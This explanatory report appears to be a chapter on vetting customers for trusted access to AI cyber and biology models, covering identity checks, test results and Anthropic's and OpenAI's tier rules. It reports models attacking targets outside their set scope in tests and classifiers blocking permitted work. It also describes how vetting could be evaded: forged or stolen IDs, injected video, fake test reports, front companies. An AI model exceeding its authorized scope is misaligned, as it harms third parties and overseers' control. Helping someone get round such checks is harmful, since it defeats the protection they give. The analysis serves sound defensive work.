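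So a developer can hold to a usage rule against a very powerful customer, but it may lose that customer's contractors as well. The dispute is also a reason to read a government's contract separately from the public policy. Anthropic allows itself to tailor restrictions for certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI approves national-security uses case by case, within principles that rule out mass domestic surveillance. Permissions in OpenAI's existing agreements continued to apply after it changed its policy, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). A safety case that cites only the published rules may therefore be wrong about the customers with the most unusual uses.

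### Open-weight models

All of this enforcement depends on the developer running the model. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no prompts and has no account to close.

Some developers attach usage rules to models that anyone can download. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a set of models for building medical software. Users may not use them for dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, or let others do so, and the same rules apply to modified versions. A hospital's lawyers will take these rules seriously, but someone who downloads a model to commit a crime won't, and Google would learn of the misuse only if the results came to light. Its only way to enforce the policy would then be a lawsuit, and only if it could identify the person responsible.

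A license of this kind can still be useful, because it informs honest users of the limits and gives the developer a legal claim against a company that openly ignores them. But the developer can't assume that the license restricts who uses the model. The safety case for an open-weight model has to rest on an inability argument that holds even after someone modifies the model.

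## Checking who a customer is

To ban someone for good, or to find them after an attack, a developer has to tie an account to a real person. The usual reference for doing this online is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), standard SP 800-63-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sets out three steps: single out one person, confirm that their documents and the details on them are genuine, and confirm that the applicant is the person the documents belong to.

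### An identity check, step by step

1. The applicant photographs a physical document with a phone. OpenAI takes passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards and residence permits, among others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts scans, screenshots or a license stored on a phone.
2. Software tests whether the document is real. It looks for signs of tampering and compares the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable lines. A stricter check also looks up the name and document number in official records, which can expose a well-made card for a person who doesn't exist.
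3. The applicant takes a selfie, and a liveness test judges whether a living person is in front of the camera. Active tests ask the person to do something, while passive tests only analyze the image.
4. Software compares the selfie with the photo on the document and accepts the pair if they are similar enough. A stricter setting keeps out more impostors and rejects more rightful owners.
5. The vendor compares the applicant's details with sanctions lists. OpenAI has used the vendor Persona to screen new signups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update, with further checks or a manual review as needed. (Nationality rules are a separate matter, covered in "When governments decide who may be a customer".)
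6. The system passes the applicant, rejects them or asks for more information.
7. A rejected applicant may be able to try again or appeal, depending on the developer.

### Checking a business

In a business check, OpenAI may compare the company details an applicant enters with registration or tax records and screen the organization for compliance risks. The legal name must match the records exactly.

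Checking an applicant's details against a public company register can establish that the company exists, but not that the applicant works there. In many countries anyone can look up a company's name, address and registration number. An impostor could copy a hospital's details from the register and apply in its name, and every field would match. Evidence of authority can distinguish the hospital's head of IT from the impostor, such as a letter from a director that the developer confirms by calling the hospital's published phone number.

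OpenAI may request proof that the applicant is authorized to complete the check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the company's details and the applicant's photo ID, but not proof of authority. The ID is still useful, because an impostor has to show a face and a document.

OpenAI's original "Verified Organization" check, as IT Brew described it, required one person's government ID, so it verified a person. By October 2026, OpenAI had added company records to the check and limited each person to verifying one account or organization, with no stated period after which they could verify another. The earlier limit was one organization per ID every 90 days.

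The research firm Forrester gave a likely reason for such limits in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. Organizations are easier to vet if each developer acts for only one. But a freelancer who sets up accounts for three clients can verify only one of them.

### How strong a remote check is

NIST grades identity checks by assurance level. Level 1 is meant to limit automated mass enrollment and invented identities. Level 2 adds protection against basic forgery, stolen documents and attacks on a particular person. Level 3 is meant to protect against advanced forgery. It requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant in person or through a kiosk that the service controls, so a check on the applicant's own phone can't reach level 3.

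Levels 1 and 2 differ partly in the documents they require. According to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, level 2 requires either two pieces of evidence, at least one of them "strong", or a single "superior" piece with a digital signature that the service verifies. The service can read such a signature from the chip in a modern passport, but not from a photo of the passport.

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for would usually meet the standard's evidence rule for level 1 but not for level 2. The checks could meet the level 2 rule if the vendor also read the passport's chip or confirmed a second item, such as a phone account, in the background. Neither company claims a level in its instructions, and neither has to, because the standard is voluntary for private companies. Anyone judging a safety case should ask which level the check meets and who assessed it.

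NIST's levels cover only individual people, so the business check has no equivalent grade. The standard also doesn't cover whether someone is suitable for a service. Of the seven parts of the claim, a passed identity check supports only identity, up to its level. A business check adds some support for affiliation if the developer also confirms the applicant's authority. Screening against sanctions lists removes a few known names, which adds very little support for personal reliability.

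The checks provide no evidence of a customer's profession or purpose, so the testing firm's bookkeeper would pass too. They also provide little evidence of who uses the account the next day. NIST addresses part of this second problem by requiring services to attach the login credential during the identity check or confirm later that the same person is present.

### What independent tests measured

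The US Department of Homeland Security tested each part of the check separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update covered the results in three articles: *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

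| Part tested | Systems | Rejecting honest applicants | Accepting attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | 7 | 3 of 7 stayed within the limit | 2 of 7 stayed within the limit |
| Active liveness | 6 | 2 of 6 stayed within the limit | 3 of 6 stayed within the limit |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 8 of 12 stayed within the limit | 1 of 12 stayed within the limit |
| Selfie match | 16 | 3 of 16 rejected more than half | 7 of 16 were acceptable against impostors of similar demographics |

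The document test used genuine IDs from Maryland and California and fakes from a federal investigations lab. The limit was 10 percent for both fakes accepted and genuine IDs rejected, according to Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*. Microblink, a vendor, reports that its own system accepted 0.88 percent of fakes and rejected 3.15 percent of genuine IDs. Another system rejected 0.6 percent of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8 percent of fakes. A third rejected more than 97 percent of genuine IDs and accepted more than 10 percent of fakes.

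The most relevant of these numbers depends on the attack. Someone who buys a forged license with their own photo on it will pass the liveness test and the selfie match, because the face is theirs. Only the document test and any lookup in official records can stop them, and document testing was the weakest part overall.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a fake document will be accepted. If a system accepts 10 percent of fakes, the most that NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* allow, and each attempt is independent, someone with ten different fakes has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. At Microblink's rate, the chance is about 8 percent. Real attempts are probably not independent, since ten cards from the same forger may share a detectable flaw. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to count attempts per device as well as per account, and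 to look up the document number wherever the issuer offers that service.

When an attacker uses a stolen genuine ID, the document passes, so the selfie match has to catch them. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. The better systems still performed well against similar impostors. Shufti, a vendor, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or 1 in 5,000.

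Attackers can also fake the face. The liveness tests covered presentation attacks, in which someone holds up a photo or wears a mask. The best passive system, from the vendor Paravision, accepted 1.7 percent of these attacks and rejected under 0.5 percent of real people. These figures don't apply to injection attacks, in which the attacker skips the camera and feeds a forged video straight into the software. NIST requires services to look for virtual cameras and altered media, but acknowledges that all remote checks are vulnerable to such attacks in some way.

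None of these tests measured the simplest evasion, paying a real person with a real passport to take the check (covered in "How outsiders get in through false, bought or stolen accounts"). Most of the results are anonymous, and the articles don't name Persona among the participants. A developer that relies on Persona in a safety case would need to show Persona's own error rates, preferably from an independent lab.

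### Honest people who fail

Testing each part in a lab understates how often the whole process fails. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues worked with the US General Services Administration to test five commercial products on 3,991 people across the United States. Participants used their own phones in their own surroundings. Each photographed an ID and took a selfie for all five products, in random order, without learning whether they had passed.

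The product with the fewest rejections turned away 10.5 percent of the genuine applicants in the study. Three others rejected between 14 and 16 percent, and the worst rejected 53.1 percent. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. The real rates may be higher, since the study left out people who gave up partway. The study also did not measure how many fraudsters got through, so the product with the fewest rejections may not be the best one for a developer.

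The *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs reports a much better result. The liveness and matching steps rejected 0.7 percent, but that is only about one of the 148 volunteers. A developer should plan for the American figures and expect at least one honest applicant in ten to fail the first attempt.

The two companies handle failed checks differently. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a help form so that a person can review the case. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't give further details about a decision. People can retry or appeal only if the particular check allows it, and repeated attempts may get them blocked. OpenAI's general help page, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, also rules out exceptions. Those who fail keep the access they had before.

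Identity verification has been hard on some paying customers. One wrote in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, that Persona had approved his documents on August 8, 2025, but OpenAI still denied him access, so his team was looking at competitors. Others have complained that their verification links expired partway through and could not be renewed. These are anecdotes, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how common such cases are. Some people also have no acceptable document, for example because they have only a temporary paper license.

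Services that follow NIST's standard must offer a way to resolve failed checks that is easy to find and use. NIST also recommends trusted referees, trained staff authorized to decide unusual cases, such as a recent change of name.

There is a security argument for OpenAI's refusal to override results. An attacker could bribe or deceive an employee who can approve failed applicants, and NIST warns of collusion wherever staff take part in the process. Automatic decisions may be the only affordable option for the millions of people who use ordinary models. A trusted-access program has far fewer applicants, and each wrongly rejected defender matters more, so letting a trained referee ask for a second document is probably worth the risk.

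Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic may ban an account even after its owner passes verification, for example if the owner is underage.

### The Persona dispute

People objected from the start to handing over their IDs and faces. On the day OpenAI launched its check, a user in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* predicted that the data would be auctioned once a "partner" went bankrupt or got hacked.

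On February 16, 2026, three security researchers reported that Persona had left source maps exposed on a web address under withpersona-gov.com. Source maps let anyone reconstruct a website's readable code. Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that nearly 2,500 files were exposed and that the code included checks of faces against watchlists. The researchers counted 269 possible checks. Discord, a chat platform that had used Persona to verify ages, distanced itself from the company.

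Persona replied that this exposed code, not people's data. In the company's *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026) wrote that the address was not a production system and that Persona disabled it within an hour of learning of the post. Persona also said in March that no customer uses all 269 checks and that it works with no federal agency, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). The Blaze, a conservative news outlet, reported that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote in an email that OpenAI does not use the product that compares faces with watchlists. He said Persona keeps data for at most three years.

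One of the researchers, who goes by vmfunc (2026), published the correspondence and credited Persona with a fast fix. But vmfunc wrote that Song's first email did not answer most of the researchers' questions, including one about the purpose of a system named "openai-watchlistdb". Outside specialists told DL News that the research looked credible, though one said many questions remained about what the platform is for and who uses it.

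The system's name alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because OpenAI had already said publicly that it used Persona to screen signups against sanctions lists. It is unclear whether that screening used names or faces. Website code can show which checks a vendor offers, but it is poor evidence of which ones a particular customer uses. Song's denial is specific, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its list of checks.

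The dispute also raises the question of how long to keep the images. In the American study of five products, the vendors had to delete everything within 24 hours. A developer that wants to find a culprit months later needs the name and document number, but not the selfie. The one real benefit of keeping the selfie is that software can search for a banned person who returns with a different document. NIST permits such searches if they wrongly flag no more than 1 in 1,000 people, and requires a human to review a match before the service turns anyone away, since the match may be a twin.

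## Checking that a customer does security work

A bookkeeper at a security testing firm can pass an identity check as easily as a penetration tester can. To limit exploit development to people who do security work, an AI developer also needs evidence of what its customers do for a living. Anthropic and OpenAI both collect such evidence, and they ask for more of it as the access gets more dangerous.

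### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026 the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access. That September, Anthropic told one successful applicant in an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the account's safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". The tiers that replaced the single level have fixed contents, which Anthropic describes in its instructions for applicants.

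| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detectors, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
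| Evidence of the work | The applicant's description | Certifications, registry listings, credited vulnerabilities or redacted reports, depending on the applicant | Authorization to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't cover |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Defense Access requires very little evidence that an applicant works in security. An organization verifies its business, describes its security work, accepts the terms and attests that it follows a couple of login rules. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the eligible researchers as those "with a record of reported vulnerabilities", but Anthropic asks individuals only for an ID, possibly a selfie, and a description of their work. A record probably helps without being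 formally required. Since all three tiers include the Mythos models, Anthropic's strongest at hacking, a safety case for the Defense tier has to rest mainly on what the safeguards still block there.

For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on who is applying:

- An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name. It can be an accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST, or full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. A recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities, also counts, as does the authority to issue CVE numbers.
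- A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, redacted test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
- A company's in-house red team needs proof that the company takes security seriously, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also names the team and its lead, gives a rough headcount, confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and shows the team's skill through certifications, public research or a redacted report. Operators of critical infrastructure add their listing in a sector registry.
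- A government red team needs the same as an in-house one, minus the proof of a security program.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as a certification directory or a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This preference is sensible because a screenshot is easier for an applicant to alter than an entry on CREST's website.

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access jointly with the US government (see "When governments decide who may be a customer"). Running a power station isn't enough to qualify a company, and most companies that run one belong in the Defense tier.

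Some organizations entered the tier through an earlier program, Project Glasswing, whose partners had to meet security criteria set by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it planned to favor essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in the next round. In October it moved the existing members into Specialized Access without requiring them to win approval again for current models. Roughly 200 organizations therefore hold the least restricted access based on an earlier review. That review may have been stricter than the new one, but anyone judging a safety case for this tier needs to see both sets of criteria.

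### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it started adding levels for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August the program has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after OpenAI's security product line. This is how OpenAI describes them as of late November:

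| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing extra; normal safeguards, no cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Organizations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
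| Daybreak Red with a further approval | Selected organizations | GPT-6 Cyber |

The models with "Cyber" in their names are cyber-permissive, meaning that OpenAI trained them to refuse less security work. OpenAI tested the models with requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around logins and chaining several exploits together, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests, or 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Cyber, completed 57.3 percent, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

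Blue makes so little difference on this test because it removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still declines. Blue is meant for defensive work, which the test doesn't cover. The test is OpenAI's own and predates the newest models, but it suggests that vetting has to be strict for Red, since a criminal with access to Red would get nearly all the help they wanted with this kind of request, while access to Blue would add almost none.

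OpenAI publishes much less than Anthropic about the evidence it wants. Its reviewers may ask about an organization's security capabilities, the work it plans to do and "trust information", and Red requires stronger verification than Blue. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem. That last factor has little to do with whether an applicant will misuse the model, and it presumably favors well-known applicants. The first members OpenAI named in April included Bank of America, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, but also smaller specialists such as iVerify and SpecterOps. Customers who buy a contract aren't guaranteed admission.

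An attacker can read Anthropic's checklist and assemble a file to match it, which is harder to do with OpenAI's vaguer criteria. But an outsider can judge how demanding Anthropic's checklist is, whereas they have to trust that OpenAI's reviewers are strict. A developer with unpublished criteria should at least show them to whoever assesses its safety case.

OpenAI's public figures for the program's size are also imprecise. In April it was scaling up to "thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams", but that was a plan, made before either current tier existed. GPT-6 Cyber started with far fewer users. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), OpenAI gave the model first to a select group of Red customers on November 5, planned to reach the whole tier within weeks, and set up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI rates the model "Critical",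 the top cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. In September, Google likewise offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

### An independent bug hunter applies

Suppose a woman in Porto makes a living from bug bounties. She finds flaws in companies' websites and reports them for a reward.

A bug bounty researcher who wants Anthropic to approve her security work needs a paid plan. She passes the identity check as an individual, describes her work and accepts the terms. She can expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic counts her independent bounty research as internal use, so she doesn't need the additional approval for client work.

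OpenAI also requires a paid plan, and she has to secure her account with a physical key before the identity check. She then waits for a decision, and passing these steps doesn't guarantee approval.

The decision is easy when an applicant has 40 published credits for finding vulnerabilities. It is harder when she is 19, has been learning for six months and has no credits. Bug bounties turn newcomers like her into professionals, but on paper she looks the same as someone who wants to break into their old school's grading system. Anthropic's published requirements for Defense Access don't exclude her, so a reviewer may have to decide based on a paragraph she wrote herself.

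Even after a customer is approved, it can be unclear whether their tier covers a particular request. Suppose a bug bounty hunter finds a flaw in a payment app that exposes other customers' receipts, and the bounty is larger if she can show that the flaw leads to a full account takeover. Confirming the flaw is Defense work, but building the takeover looks a lot like exploit development, which Anthropic reserves for the Red Team tier. Classifiers have to make this blurry distinction for each request, and Anthropic warns that they still sometimes block work that a tier permits.

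She can't apply for the higher tier as an individual at either company, though OpenAI mentions that a few individuals have Red access as exceptions. She can register a company, however. For a testing firm, one recent CVE credit in the firm's own name is enough to match Anthropic's list of evidence, which in that case sets no minimum age for the firm and doesn't require certified staff. The credit could be for a serious flaw in an operating system or a minor bug in an obscure website plugin. She would also have to attest to several security controls, including background checks, which in a one-person firm means a check on herself.

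A company that matches the list isn't guaranteed approval, and a reviewer may well hesitate to approve one founded last month. But that would be her own judgment, since the published evidence rules wouldn't stop her from approving it. Anthropic should probably also require one year of registration for the CVE option, as it already does for small firms without such proof.

### A small testing firm applies

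A five-person firm in Leeds might be three years old and have three testers. Two of them hold the OSCP, a certification that candidates earn by breaking into practice machines. The firm itself has no accreditation or CVE credits.

The owner applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access, giving her own ID and the firm's registration number. She attests to six controls, including background checks, devices that the firm controls and limits on outbound network traffic. As evidence, she submits a link to the firm's website, the two certifications and a redacted report from a job for a chain of dental clinics. The review will probably take more than two weeks. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits.

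The redacted report is the hardest evidence for the reviewer to judge. The firm has rightly blacked out the client's name, so the reviewer can tell whether the report reads like competent work but can't phone the clinics to ask whether the job took place. A language model can write a plausible penetration-test report about an invented client in a minute. A client reference would be better evidence because it gives the reviewer someone to call, but Anthropic accepts either. The certifications are harder to fake because the issuer can confirm them. They show that two people passed an exam, but the reviewer still has to find out whether those two work for the firm today.

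Anthropic may also consider who the firm's clients are. It is more cautious about organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the model's abilities. If police forces provide half of the Leeds firm's income, someone at Anthropic has to decide whether that counts as "primarily".

If the firm is admitted to the program, it still needs separate approval for client work before it can use the model on the clinics' website. The target time for this approval is about a week. The firm's own staff must run the model and review its output, and the clinics may receive only the finished result. The firm can be removed from the program for serving clients before it has this approval.

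OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to a firm like this. They permit work on systems that the customer is explicitly authorized to test, which seems to include the clinics' website, but they also restrict Daybreak to internal use and exclude work that faces the customer's own clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate partner program for firms that want to build the models into client services. Its members include Accenture, IBM, KPMG and the testing firm NCC Group. Members keep the access themselves and agree on the limits of each job with the client. It is unclear whether the three testers in Leeds need to join this program to check a dentist's booking page, so they should ask OpenAI before they start.

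If Anthropic turns the firm down, the firm can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. This is fair to an honest owner who uploaded the wrong document, but it also lets a dishonest applicant find out which documents fail, unless the reviewers compare each application with the earlier ones.

### Checked, attested or assumed

Anthropic can check some facts about the Leeds firm directly. For others it has only the owner's attestation, and it has to assume the rest.

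| Part of the claim | Anthropic can check | The customer attests | Anthropic assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The owner's ID, the firm's registration | Nothing | The firm knows who its testers really are |
| Affiliation | Email addresses at the firm's domain | Everyone uses a company account | Former staff have lost their accounts |
| Profession | Certifications, public listings, the look of a redacted report | What the team does | The people at the keyboard are the ones with the skills |
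| Purpose | The design of the client service | Authorization for each test (in-house and government teams) | Each client has the right to have its target attacked |
| Personal reliability | Nothing | Background checks | Nobody on the team will misuse the access |
| Exclusive use | Login settings and the number of users | Company-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic | Nobody else gives the model instructions |
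| Continued validity | Signs of misuse in the firm's requests | Nothing on a fixed schedule | Nothing important has changed since the review |

In the purpose row, Anthropic asks in-house and government teams, which mostly attack their own employers' systems, to confirm that someone authorized each test. Oddly, its list of evidence for testing firms, which attack other people's systems for money, leaves this out. The terms a firm signs may cover authorization, and Anthropic could also ask about it when it separately approves client work. Still, adding one line to the application would fix the omission.

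A firm that signs a false attestation gives the developer a clear reason to remove it, and an honest firm with a careful lawyer will start running background checks if it doesn't already. But an attestation doesn't protect against someone who set up the firm to get access. A safety case should therefore label these facts as attested and not list them as controls in place.

A developer could verify several attestations by asking for an audit. For in-house teams, Anthropic already accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The same report from a testing firm could cover its devices and networks. The Leeds firm might not be able to afford an audit, though, and would then lose access while a company with ten times its staff and no better intentions kept it. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for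 audits only from customers with more than a certain number of users.

### What stays banned in every tier

Some uses remain prohibited whatever evidence a customer provides. Anthropic bans destructive attacks and extortion in every tier, and it also prohibits physical damage, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent.

The ban on physical damage applies even in the Specialized tier, where the work is testing things like power grids. A team there may look for a way into the system that controls a substation, but it may not use the model to burn out a transformer. These bans don't hinder honest testers much, because a tester's job is usually to prove that an attack is possible and stop there. But some clients want to know whether their service would survive a flood of traffic, and their testers will need other tools for that.

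The ban on stated malicious intent is easy to enforce but weak, because it stops only people who reveal their intent.

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy is mostly about permission, though it also prohibits dual-use work with malicious intent. OpenAI doesn't let members resell access or pass it on to others.

OpenAI has tried to build part of this rule into the model. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher specifies, and tested this by giving the model a hard task alongside other services that were easy to break into. The model attacked something outside its scope in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Riley. With safety instructions added, it never did so in the test. This helps honest testers most, since their main worry is that the tool will attack somebody else's network. But the user sets the scope, so if a thief lists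 a bank's servers as the authorized target, a model that respects scope will still attack them.

### What past work shows about the next job

Most of the evidence in both programs is about skill. A certification shows that someone could break into a practice network when they took the exam, and a CVE credit shows that they once found a real flaw. A developer also wants to know whether the person will attack systems they shouldn't, and these credentials don't show that, since a skilled criminal can hold them too.

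Checking for skill keeps some attackers out. People who can't write their own exploits gain the most from a model that writes them, and they will struggle to produce two certified testers and a client reference. The check is much less effective against experts, who can still work much faster with the model. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6 Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. His firm is an OpenAI partner and OpenAI published the remark, so it may be generous, but an expert attacker could expect a similar benefit.

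A record of reported flaws is also weak evidence about a customer's intent, though it is better than none. Someone who has reported 40 vulnerabilities to the companies responsible could have sold them to criminals instead. But the developer sees only the reported ones, so the person's public profile would look the same if they had found 43 and sold three.

A certificate can't show that a firm is authorized to do its next job, because the client, the target and the permission may not exist yet when the firm applies. The Leeds firm's redacted report, which shows that the dental clinics hired it last spring, can't establish that it has permission to attack a hotel's systems in January.

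A developer could ask to see the contract for each job and let the model attack only the systems listed in it. Neither company includes this in its published admission rules. The check would be slow, clients might object to sharing their contracts with an AI company, and a contract would be about as easy to forge as a report. It may still be worthwhile for a tier where the model completes 95 percent of advanced attack requests. An easier version would require each firm to keep the signed authorization for every test and produce it within a day when monitoring flags an attack on a named system. The firm in Leeds would already have the hotel's signature, while a firm that had made up the job would have a day to forge one, and a phone call to the hotel could expose the forgery.

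## Checking that a customer does legitimate biology

AI developers that give professionals more access for biology work ask mostly about the customer's institution. A hotel that hires a security firm to attack its systems can confirm that it gave permission, but a biologist's experiment rarely has an outside owner who can do the same. The closest equivalent is the biologist's employer, which approves her projects and runs the laboratory.

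### Why biology needs different evidence

Someone who finds and reports software flaws builds up a public record of defensive work. Biologists publish too, but a paper on how a virus spreads is much better evidence of its author's skill than of their intent. Honest projects can look alarming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A dishonest applicant can also copy an honest project description word for word.

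Harm in biology is also harder to reverse. After a cyberattack, a company can patch the flaw, reset its passwords and restore its files from a backup, but nobody can undo an outbreak. Even if a developer catches a malicious customer early and closes the account, the customer keeps any answers already received.

But biology usually gives the developer more time. An exploit can work within minutes, while a biological attack takes laboratory work that a model can't do for the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the studies of how much models help. In a randomized study of 153 people, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of tasks done at a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. According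 to another analysis, the laboratory studies understate the risk, and the models in the randomized study are now well out of date, so a safety case shouldn't rely heavily on the laboratory studies. An attacker usually also has to order synthetic DNA, and suppliers can check their customers too ("How to test a vetting system and estimate its failures" covers covert tests of those checks).

### The programs at Anthropic and OpenAI

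Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It narrowed the block in August 2026, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its own tests. Patients could then ask about lab results, and students could ask about cell biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

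Professionals can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. This is the separate program for biologists that Anthropic was planning in June. OpenAI has several programs, which differ in which models they cover.

| Program | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
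| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Whatever the remaining safeguards catch, and everything the usage policy bans |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose mission fits the research | OpenAI's general models for biology work | Any use outside the approved application |
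| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with a Business or Enterprise agreement | A biology model for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments | The Research models |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same organizations, after a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organizations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Use by anyone outside the organization, as in Discovery |

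GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. Its first customers in April 2026 included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A company like Moderna is easy to vet because anyone can confirm that it makes vaccines. Vetting became harder when OpenAI later created a way for laboratories at American universities to get access.

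OpenAI's clearest statement of what it blocks for everyone is *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page that was current in July 2026. The program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements. Their users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks. Anthropic similarly keeps a refined set of safeguards in place for vetted biologists.

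Which models a developer gates also matters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on the company's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 percent. For that skill, the filters on Opus hold back nearly as much capability as the restrictions on Mythos, so a safety case that covers only the strongest model would leave out the Opus filters.

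### What an applicant has to show

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form for its general models, asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and the authority to apply for the organization. The research must be consistent with the institution's mission, which is a useful test because a reviewer can check it from outside. A children's hospital that wants help with vaccine research passes easily, while a freight company would need to explain its request. The list of acceptable purposes is broad, though, and includes "life-sciences diligence", which seems to cover investors studying a biotech company.

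Customers also promise to have channels for reporting misconduct, to name someone who watches for insider threats and oversees access to the program, and to review periodically who has access. They must run background checks "where appropriate", so the customer decides when to run them. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorized access. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* adds that only people with a defined, approved need may use the model and that the organization must remove access promptly. Most of these conditions are attestations, like the ones the Leeds firm signed, so they belong in the same column of a safety case.

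If a vaccine laboratory at an American university wants GPT-Rosalind and the university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the head of the laboratory applies and later manages who has access. Approval covers only that laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that a university email address doesn't extend it to other laboratories there. This is much better than accepting anyone with a university address, because undergraduates and administrators have those addresses too. But the head of the laboratory has a conflict of interest, since they vouch for the laboratory and also want the model.

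Companies go through one more step, in which an authorized employee applies and a verified owner or administrator of the account separately accepts the terms and activates access. An impostor would have to deceive or control both people, although a front company could supply them.

OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, probably because organizations in Research have passed a more demanding review and alarms would constantly interrupt their work. The customers with the strongest biology models therefore face lighter monitoring, so the case that the Research tier is safe depends more on the review having been right.

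### Which answers a verified biologist should get

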